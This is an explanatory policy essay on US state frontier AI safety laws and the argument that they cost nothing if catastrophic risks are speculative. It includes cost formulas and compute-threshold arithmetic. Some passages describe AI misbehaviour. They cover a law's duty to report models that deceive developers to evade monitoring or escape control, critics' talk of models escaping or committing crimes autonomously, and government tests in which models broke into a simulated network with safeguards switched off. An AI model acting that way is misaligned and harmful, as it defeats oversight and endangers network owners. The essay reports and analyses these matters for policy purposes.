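# The argument that AI safety bills cost nothing if catastrophic risks are speculative

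## The bills and the charge that their risks are science fiction

Frontier AI safety bills impose duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to prevent disasters such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, or an AI system that commits serious crimes without human direction. California's legislature passed the best-known of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws. Opponents have said throughout that these disasters are science fiction, and supporters have tried to use that charge as a reason to let the bills pass.

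### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable and most expensive to train at its time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes such models as large systems, trained on vast datasets, that people reuse across many applications. Which models count changes as the technology advances, and some definitions include only models more capable than any that exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has used the term for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", according to the law firm Akin in *California Senate Bill 294*. Taken literally, that definition would limit a law about frontier models to future systems whose behaviour nobody has yet observed, which leaves the law open to the complaint that it deals in hypotheticals.

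"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators turned to a quantity developers can count, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Training feeds the model enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and the total is measured in FLOP. The bills repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2024, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of these chips running constantly at that speed would need just under four months.

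Compute measures effort and is only a rough guide to danger. Models have tended to grow more capable as developers used more of it, so a FLOP threshold can identify frontier models, but no one can tell from the count whether a given model would help anyone make a weapon. When Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the Californian bills, introduced SB 1047, his office announced in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a system at the threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today", so by his own account the bill covered no model that existed when he introduced it.

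### Why legislators did not wait for the harm

Safety law usually follows accidents. The United States regulated steam boilers after boilers exploded, and meat packing after the public learned what was in the meat. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that draws lessons about AI from the industrial revolution, presents SB 1047 as an attempt to act before the harm occurs.

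Wiener gave his reasons for regulating before harm occurs in a September 2023 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The release cited an analysis in which the computation used for the largest systems had doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of a decade, and inferred that models might develop "new and surprising capabilities very rapidly". Wiener also said that society had let social media spread without first evaluating the risks, and that repeating the mistake with AI "would be far more costly". Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, added that regulation tends to lag behind the harms of new technologies, and that with advanced AI this approach is "unacceptably dangerous".

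The release also quoted Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which Wiener's office had consulted. He said that a requirement to look for early warning signs could remove most of the risk "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". His claim about modest precautions against a real danger is easy to confuse with the claim that precautions cost nothing when the danger is imaginary.

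Prominent scientists shared the worry. In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, and associated the severe risks with the next generation of AI. The bill's findings also described future risks. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, quoted a passage in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* saying that future development in AI "may also have the potential to be used to create novel threats". Both sides therefore agreed that the catastrophes had not happened, but differed on what followed from that.

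### From SB 294 to the Illinois law

The 2023 release announced SB 294, an intent bill that Wiener published as a sketch to draw comment. It could not move through the legislature at that stage of the year. SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024 with full legislative text. It would have required developers of models above certain thresholds, called "covered models", to write a safety protocol, test for catastrophic risk and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue. The bill was aimed at "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

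The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. Wiener amended it heavily in August, dropping a proposed new regulatory division and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. The releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give different counts of 49–15 and 29–9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and ignored where people would use them.

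After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts and asked them, in words later quoted by Wiener's office, for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Their work informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. The bill passed its final Senate vote 29–8 on 13 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

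In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which returned attention to the states (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in *The new frontier* that the amendment brought the New York law "neatly into alignment with California".

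Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The act is the first of the state laws to require outside audits of large developers. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that the House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

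Those margins are much wider than 48–16. Legislators may have come to take the risks more seriously, or they may have found disclosure easier to vote for than the threat of lawsuits; the vote counts don't show which. Disclosure also has some unexpected support. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress proposed a draft that would make the three states' approach federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive framework as of September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

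### The charge

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the charge early, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, which appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in April 2024. He pointed to the bill's references to models that break the law autonomously and to model weights that "escape" from data centres, and called them "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". In August, KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent figures in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, were dismissing the worries as science fiction. Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor and investor, asked whether startups should be hiring lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks".

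The Economist took the same side that month in *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good* (2024), which opens with a line from HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The editorial argued that SB 1047 rested mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" in AI catastrophe and that Newsom should veto it.

Members of Congress were more measured. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while it neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A week later, she and seven other California Democrats made a similar complaint to Newsom, adding "extreme misuse scenarios" to the risks they said the bill overemphasized (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back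 on California's AI bill*, 2024). The ridicule continued with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, when The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* joked that the two states feared a model going "semi-sentient".

Much of this mockery concerns one kind of harm, an AI system escaping its makers' control. SB 1047 also covered people using a model to attack infrastructure or build a weapon, and its supporters relied on that when arguing for it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, told KQED that nobody had to find a Terminator scenario plausible to support the bill, because the threat from hackers and hostile states was reason enough.

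### Impossible, improbable or unproven

"Science fiction" can mean that a harm is impossible, that it is improbable, or that nobody has evidence of it yet. The critics switched between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph. The distinction matters because different facts would disprove each claim.

Few people claimed outright that catastrophic risks were impossible. One critic who did, quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*, wrote of "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks". A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), came close. It cited academic research for the view that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose "no existential threat to humanity". Even if that research is right, it does not affect most of the bill. A person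 can misuse a model that cannot learn by itself, and a cyberattack can cost $500 million without threatening human survival. The Economist made a better argument of this type, that nuclear and biological weapons require tightly controlled tools and materials. But that argument does not cover attacks on computer networks, which do not require such materials.

The claim that catastrophe is improbable is more defensible, and is probably what many people mean when they call the risks science fiction. For example, Ben Lorica, who writes on the AI industry, puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side" in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) and would rather govern applications through existing law. But a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $500 million loss is worth $500,000 a year to avoid, not counting any deaths, so people who hold this view still have to estimate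 the expected loss and cannot dismiss the subject.

Lofgren found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and the NetChoice letter said that nobody had ever used one to do so. By November 2026, formerly hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* reported that models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to external databases. (Ball sat on the report's advisory group.) These examples refute the broad claim that the dangers exist only on paper, but not the narrower complaint about mass casualties, since neither was a mass-casualty event.

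Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a legislature may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for better evidence. Lofgren worried about acting too early, for a reason that does not depend on the odds of disaster. She wrote that the tests and standards developers would need to comply did not yet exist, so the bill would impose requirements that the science could not support.

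Lofgren and the coalition were certain that the legislation would be a burden, though they regarded the harm it was meant to prevent as hypothetical. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, and called this "not entirely speculative", since Meta had just held back a model from Europe.

Supporters answered that critics could not consistently call the risks science fiction and the bills burdensome. If the catastrophes are fiction, they argued, then duties tied to mass-casualty harm, or to training runs of a size that hardly anyone attempts, will burden nobody. On this reasoning, the people most convinced that the risks are imaginary have the least reason to oppose the bills.

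## The argument and what it assumes

Supporters put this reply in several ways. The versions look alike, but some are much easier to defend than others.

### Three versions of the reply

The boldest version, which can be called the no-burden argument, is that a law against impossible harms burdens nobody. A reader using the name FeepingCreature put it most plainly in the comments of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had criticised SB 1047. FeepingCreature wrote that anyone who thinks such harms cannot occur should regard the bill as "a total non-factor", and asked, "Who cares if you're liable for something that won't happen?"

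The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a similar view in replies to readers under his 2024 blog post *In Support of SB 1047*. He wrote that people who find it ridiculous to imagine current AI causing serious harm should have "no objection to a liability regime", since such a regime matters only if harm occurs. His claim is narrower than FeepingCreature's because it covers only liability. By his own summary, SB 1047 also required developers to notify the government and submit a safety plan, and those duties apply whether or not harm occurs.

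Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Lofgren, answers the science fiction charge differently. It argues that the risks are "very tangible" and gives the examples of new pathogens and of cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. Wiener called the bill's requirements modest, which is a weaker claim than saying they cost nothing.

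In July 2024 he also told Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, that "we definitely hear contradictions" from his opponents. Some, he said, dismissed the whole subject as science fiction and the models as too limited to be dangerous, then protested that they could not possibly be liable if the catastrophes happened. This charge is about what the opponents believe and involves no claim about what the bill costs.

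The mildest version is a forced choice. In an online discussion of the bill in August 2024, one supporter argued that an opponent must hold at least one of four beliefs:

- no near-term catastrophic risk is serious enough to warrant this level of regulation;
- such risks exist, but companies should not be liable for them;
- better ways of dealing with the risks are available;
- the bill would fail, or make things worse.

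People who held these beliefs are easy to find. Lee told a reader that he was not worried about existential risks, "so the bill seems unnecessary to me". Aaronson recounts that OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate instead. The word "warrant" also gives opponents more room than the list seems to allow. Someone can think a catastrophe quite possible and still hold the first belief, if they think the regulation's costs would outweigh the reduction in risk. Making opponents choose among the four beliefs is useful because they have to say which objection they are relying on, but none of the beliefs commits them to thinking that the bill costs nothing.

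### The premises and the cost formula

Only the no-burden argument leads to the conclusion that a safety bill costs nothing. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. No AI model will cause any of the catastrophes that the law addresses.
2. The law asks nothing of a developer until a model causes such a catastrophe, or is at least able to cause one.
3. Courts and officials never blame a developer for a catastrophe that its model did not cause, and developers trust them not to.
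4. The law does not lead developers to act in ways that leave other people worse off.

If all four premises are true, the law costs nothing. Critics assert premise 1 when they call the risks science fiction. Supporters have to establish the other three, which FeepingCreature's question does not address.

A formula shows how much work those three premises do. The cost of a law to society can be written as

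*C = F + qL + U + E*

where:

- *F* is the cost of unconditional duties, meaning duties that bind every covered developer whether or not its model is dangerous;
- *q* is the chance that a developer incurs liability for a catastrophe, and *L* is the size of that liability;
- *U* is what developers lose through the chilling effect, when they give up lawful activity because they are unsure what the law requires;
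- *E* is what third parties lose, such as a business that would have built its product on a model that the developer decided not to release.

(Strictly, *qL* overstates the cost to society, because damages move money from one party to another. That makes no difference here, since the argument removes the term.)

Someone who is certain that the catastrophes cannot happen will set *q* to zero, which leaves *F + U + E*. If any benefits of the law are counted separately, none of these terms can be negative, so the total is zero only if all three are zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $2 million a year, *U* is $3 million and *E* is $5 million, and that a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 billion liability. Then *qL* is $1 million and the total is $11 million. Someone who thinks the risk is zero should lower that estimate to $10 million.

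Wiener's letter to Lofgren shows why *F* does not vanish. Under the bill, as he explains it, a company building one of the largest models has to test it for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any it finds. The developer of a harmless model has nothing to mitigate, but it still has to run the tests to find out that the model is harmless. Malcolm Sharpe, the reader arguing with FeepingCreature, made a similar point when he answered that SB 1047 "does a lot more than just impose liability" and gave its auditing requirement as an example.

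*U* depends on what developers believe, and the no-burden argument conflates developers with the people who called the risks science fiction. Those people included editors, investors and members of Congress, few of whom would have had to comply with the bill. The companies that would have had to comply mostly said the opposite. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) observed in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that every company likely to train a covered model believed, or said it believed, that its most powerful models might soon pose such risks. A company that believes this will not set *q* to zero, and its lawyers will advise caution even if The Economist is right that the danger is imaginary.

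Less obviously, disbelief in the risk can make *E* larger. Sharpe offered an example in which releasing a model brings $5 billion in benefits and leads to one disaster costing $1 billion, so stopping the release would cost society $4 billion. Someone who doesn't believe in the disaster would put that loss at the full $5 billion. So a person who thinks the risks are fictional has good reason to ignore *qL*, but even better reason than other people to worry about useful models that are never released. Sharpe was describing a ban, though, and SB 1047 prohibited release only where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. His example therefore fits a model that a developer holds back out of excessive caution better than it fits the text of the bill.

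The formula also leaves out the laws that a bill might lead to. Aaronson thought the only opposing case that made sense was to see the bill as "a stalking horse". On this view, the bill's contents hardly matter, because once legislators accept that people worried about catastrophe deserve a hearing, they will go on to pass much harsher laws. He objected that the same reasoning would rule out any regulation of AI. That is fair, but a person who is sure the risks are imaginary may be happy to accept that result. There has been little evidence since then to test the prediction. Illinois added an outside audit to what California had required a year earlier, but a single added requirement can't show whether legislatures are moving toward much harsher laws.

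### Where the contradiction charge works

Wiener's charge of contradiction avoids most of these difficulties because it addresses only one complaint. An opponent who says that a bill exposes developers to ruinous liability for catastrophes is saying that *qL* is large. If the opponent also says that the catastrophes are impossible, then *q* should be zero. The two statements can't both be true, however much the testing, audits and lost releases cost. A supporter can therefore win this exchange without showing that the bill is cheap.

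Winning this argument may not achieve much, because the opponent can drop the talk of science fiction and keep the objection to liability, or do the reverse. The charge of inconsistency also works only against someone who holds both views. Wiener attributed them to "some people". In August 2024 he complained to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about opponents who "just don't want any regulation at all of AI", and such people may well use whichever argument is convenient. But a large coalition will usually include some members who think the danger is absurd and others who fear being sued over it, and none of them need be inconsistent.

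The charge of inconsistency also assumes that opponents who call catastrophe "science fiction" mean it is impossible. An opponent who means that it is very improbable can consistently worry about liability, just as people insure their houses against fire. A small probability *q* multiplied by a huge loss *L* may still be a large enough expected loss to worry about.

Even an opponent who does mean impossible has a way out, which is to fear mistaken liability. Disasters costing $500 million happen without any help from AI. Suppose that criminals cripple a hospital network, and investigators find that at some stage they had asked a model to tidy up their code. The bill covered models that caused critical harm and also those "materially enabling" it, and a court might conclude that this one did. To allow for such cases, *q* can be split in two:

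*q = r + m*

Here *r* is the chance of liability for a catastrophe that the model caused or enabled, and *m* is the chance of liability for one that it did not. Someone certain that AI is harmless would set *r* to zero but would have no reason to lower *m*. They might even find *m* more galling, since they would see every judgment against a developer as an error. Seth Finkelstein, commenting on Aaronson's post, worried that even a developer who wins in court could spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that a model is safe or that the law does not cover it. Large companies can afford this more easily than their smaller rivals.

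Wiener had a better answer to this than the accusation of inconsistency. He told Piper that anyone could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law, for harms of any size, while only the attorney general could sue under his bill. If he was right, most of *m* existed before the bill, and opponents could fairly complain only about what the bill added.

### If the risks are unreal, so are the benefits

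Opponents can reverse the no-burden argument. A law against a harm that cannot happen prevents nothing, so whatever it costs is wasted. Lessig strongly supported SB 1047 but conceded that if you are certain the risks could not be realized, "there's no reason for this bill". Lee made the same point in remarking that the bill seemed unnecessary.

The two arguments start from the same premise, but the opponents' version is far easier to complete because any cost is enough, even an afternoon of a compliance officer's time, while supporters must show that the cost is exactly zero. Even if supporters showed this, they would only give someone who firmly disbelieves in the risks a reason to be indifferent to the law, not a reason to vote for it.

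Lessig's concession depends on the word "certain", and he went on to ask when members of Congress had become experts in AI. He distinguished people who think the severe risks unavoidable from people who think them impossible, as time travel is, and observed that most people speak in probabilities instead, for example "a 10 percent chance in 10 years". A legislator in that majority has to choose without knowing whether the risk is real. There are four possible results, where *C* is the cost of the law as before:

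| | The state passes the law | The state does not pass it |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk is real** | Society pays *C* and avoids part of the harm | Society saves *C* and suffers the whole harm |
| **The risk is not real** | Society pays *C* and gets nothing for it | Society loses nothing |

The no-burden argument is that *C* is zero in the bottom left cell. If so, passing the law is better than not passing it when the risk is real (assuming that the law is worth its cost in that case), and no worse when the risk is not real. Supporters could then defend the law without estimating the odds of a catastrophe, which is the part of the debate that people find hardest to settle. If *C* is above zero in that cell, whether to pass the law depends on those odds.

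There is reason to expect *C* to be above zero, because developers have to take precautions before anyone knows whether the risk is real. A law that makes them more careful if the risk is real will also make them more careful if it isn't, unless they have a test that distinguishes the two cases, and they would have to pay for that test. A law that cost nothing if the risk isn't real would therefore probably do little good if it is.

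With the odds back in play, the law is worth having if

*p × s × H > C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *s* is the share of that harm which the law would prevent. A 10 percent chance in ten years is about 1 percent a year. For a disaster at SB 1047's minimum of $500 million, and a law that prevents a tenth of the harm, the left side comes to $500,000 a year, which would not pay for much compliance work at several large companies. For a disaster costing $50 billion it comes to $50 million. Two people can agree on the probability and on the law's effectiveness and still disagree about the bill, because they have different disasters in mind.

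The value of *s* could also be zero or negative. A reader called Neil raised this with Aaronson in reply to the remark about liability regimes. He expected courts to judge a developer's conduct partly by its safety plan, so every company would copy the others' plans, because doing what everyone else does is the best defence. If the common plan happened to be good, the law would work. If the technology was never very dangerous, the law would be a "deadweight cost with no benefit". If the common plan had a flaw, every company would share it, and the law would have made AI safety more brittle. Neil's prediction about copying is a plausible guess.

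Neil also pointed out that a law that works and a law that was never needed look the same, since no catastrophe happens in either case. He hoped that a comparison with places that had no such law might tell them apart. That would be difficult because Wiener's bill applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. The same few companies would therefore have supplied places with and without the law.

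Lee's considered position does not quite fit the table. When a reader asked why he put the risk at zero, he answered that AI would certainly create new risks, but that he preferred to see what concrete harms emerged and then regulate those, as many states were doing with deepfakes. He was choosing between a law now and a law later. Waiting saves the cost of the law in the meantime and lets legislators learn more about what they are regulating, but it leaves the public without this law's protection against the first disaster. That is a reasonable trade for deepfakes, where each incident does limited harm and legislators can learn from many of them. It is a much worse trade for an engineered pathogen, where the first incident might kill more people than any later law could save.

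### Whether the risks are still speculative

Both the no-burden argument and its mirror image begin with "if the risks are speculative". In 2024 Wiener's case that the risks were not speculative relied largely on expert judgement. In his letter to Lofgren, he quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with such weapons as a potential threat from their models. A sceptic could reply that these were all predictions, but there are now measurements for cyberattack, one of the harms in the bill.

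The best of them come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, partly by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, a small, poorly defended company network. AISI concluded at the time that the model could attack weakly defended systems on its own once inside the network, but cautioned that real networks were harder targets. The institute then spent five months building a harder simulation, called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

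AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of these runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of the two models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's scale.

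The conditions of the test matter for what follows from it. Several of them made the task easier, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so that they started roughly where an intruder with an existing foothold would.
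- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, and had no cloud systems or real users.

Other conditions made the task harder, since the models had no login credentials or internet access and a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The missing safeguards, for example, weaken the sceptic's case less than they seem to. Without them, the test does not predict what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. But frontier AI bills are about whether developers keep adequate safeguards on dangerous models, and legislators need to know what a model can do without safeguards to judge whether they are worth requiring. The missing defenders are a more serious gap, because the test cannot show whether either model would have escaped detection or done any damage on a live network.

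Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The agency added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. So far, AI seems to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. But NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years, one of the harms that SB 1047 covered.

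Critics who call AI-enabled cyberattacks "science fiction" can therefore no longer plausibly mean that they are impossible. They can still argue that such attacks are improbable, since nobody has yet tied a $500 million attack on a power grid to a frontier model, and breaking into a simulated research company is some distance from that. AISI's tests also don't bear on pathogens or on models that escape their makers' control, so a critic may still find those scenarios fanciful. But SB 1047 put all of its critical harms under a single set of duties, so a critic who wants to set *q* to zero for the whole bill has to rule out every one of them, including cyberattacks.

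## Which models and which harms trigger the bills

The frontier AI bills all use a size test to determine which companies they cover. This test measures the computing power used to make a model, and sometimes also the cost of that computing or the developer's wealth. Each bill also has a harm test, which defines the disasters developers must guard against by setting a number of deaths or injuries and an amount of damage. Supporters who argued that the bills impose no burden until a catastrophe is close had the harm test in mind, but a company that meets the size test is covered even if no catastrophe is near.

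### How large a model has to be

The final text of SB 1047, archived online as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model created a new covered model, and became responsible for it, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise the original developer remained responsible, which matters most for open-weight models.

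President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, had already used the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The early draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The final bill dropped this test, which would have tied coverage more closely to what a model can do but would have been harder for developers to apply.

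New York started with the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, covered models whose final training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Any company that had trained a $100 million model automatically met this test, so the test mattered only for distillers. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

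California dropped the cost test in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which gives the enacted text, defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the computing that the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers of frontier models have some duties, but most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

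New York then adopted California's definitions when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Illinois also adopted them in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the signed version kept the $500 million revenue threshold.

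| Bill or law | Model | Developer | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 FLOP for more than $10 million | No separate test | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million; or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
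| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 (text passed by the Senate, 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

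SB 1047 also included some companies that don't train models. Its rules for computing clusters applied to any operator whose cluster could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 chips each performing a quadrillion. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was and what the computing was for.

### How large a harm has to be

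SB 1047 listed several critical harms that a model might cause or "materially enable". One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon made with the model's help. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. A third was an act by a model with little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Cyberattacks and crimes counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A final clause added "other grave harms" of similar severity. The bill did not say how many casualties were "mass", so a developer could not know whether ten deaths would count.

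The later laws replaced that phrase with a number and doubled the damage threshold to $1 billion. An earlier version of SB 53 set the number at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the enacted law lowered it to more than 50. The harm must now come from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state add up the damage from a series of cyberattacks. Under the New York and Illinois texts, a fall in share prices does not count as damage.

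The enacted laws also cover fewer cyberattacks than SB 1047 did. SB 53 counts an attack only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or has evaded the control of its developer or user. If criminals shut down a power grid by following a model's step-by-step instructions, the attack probably falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it does. SB 1047 explicitly covered that case. The UK's cyber agency has so far mostly described human attackers using AI tools, so the newer laws leave out the kind of cyber misuse with the best evidence behind it.

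Most of the duties apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on that scale, and a large developer has to assess that risk before it releases a model. Some of the reporting duties begin well below 50 casualties. A developer has to report an incident in which it loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured. It also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Developers might therefore have incidents to report even if AI never kills 50 people at once.

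### What a 10^26 FLOP run costs

A FLOP count becomes a dollar figure in three steps, which depend on a chip's speed, on how much of that speed training achieves (its utilisation) and on the price of renting the chip:

*cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second would average 4×10^14 at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent. A run of 10^26 operations would then need 2.5×10^11 seconds of chip time. Dividing by 3,600 converts this to about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. That is above $100 million, so a model trained this way would fall just within the scope of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. SB 53 would also cover it.

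If the price halves to $1, the same run costs about $69 million. SB 53 still covers the model but SB 1047 no longer does, even though the model is just as capable and dangerous. At that price, $100 million buys 1.44×10^26 FLOP, so the dollar test in effect raises the compute threshold by 44 percent. If the price halves again, the effective threshold doubles to about 2.9×10^26 FLOP. A chip that is twice as fast for the same rent has the same effect as halving the price.

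The margin was wider for the fine-tuning threshold. On the same assumptions, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the price would have to fall below about 48 cents before the $10 million test excluded any model that met the compute threshold.

The cost test can also treat identical models differently, at least if developers price a run by the chip-hours it uses, as cloud companies commonly do. At $2 an hour, a company that reaches 60 percent utilisation needs 46 million chip-hours for the original run and pays about $93 million. A rival at 40 percent utilisation pays $139 million for the same number of operations, so SB 1047 would have covered the rival but not the more efficient company.

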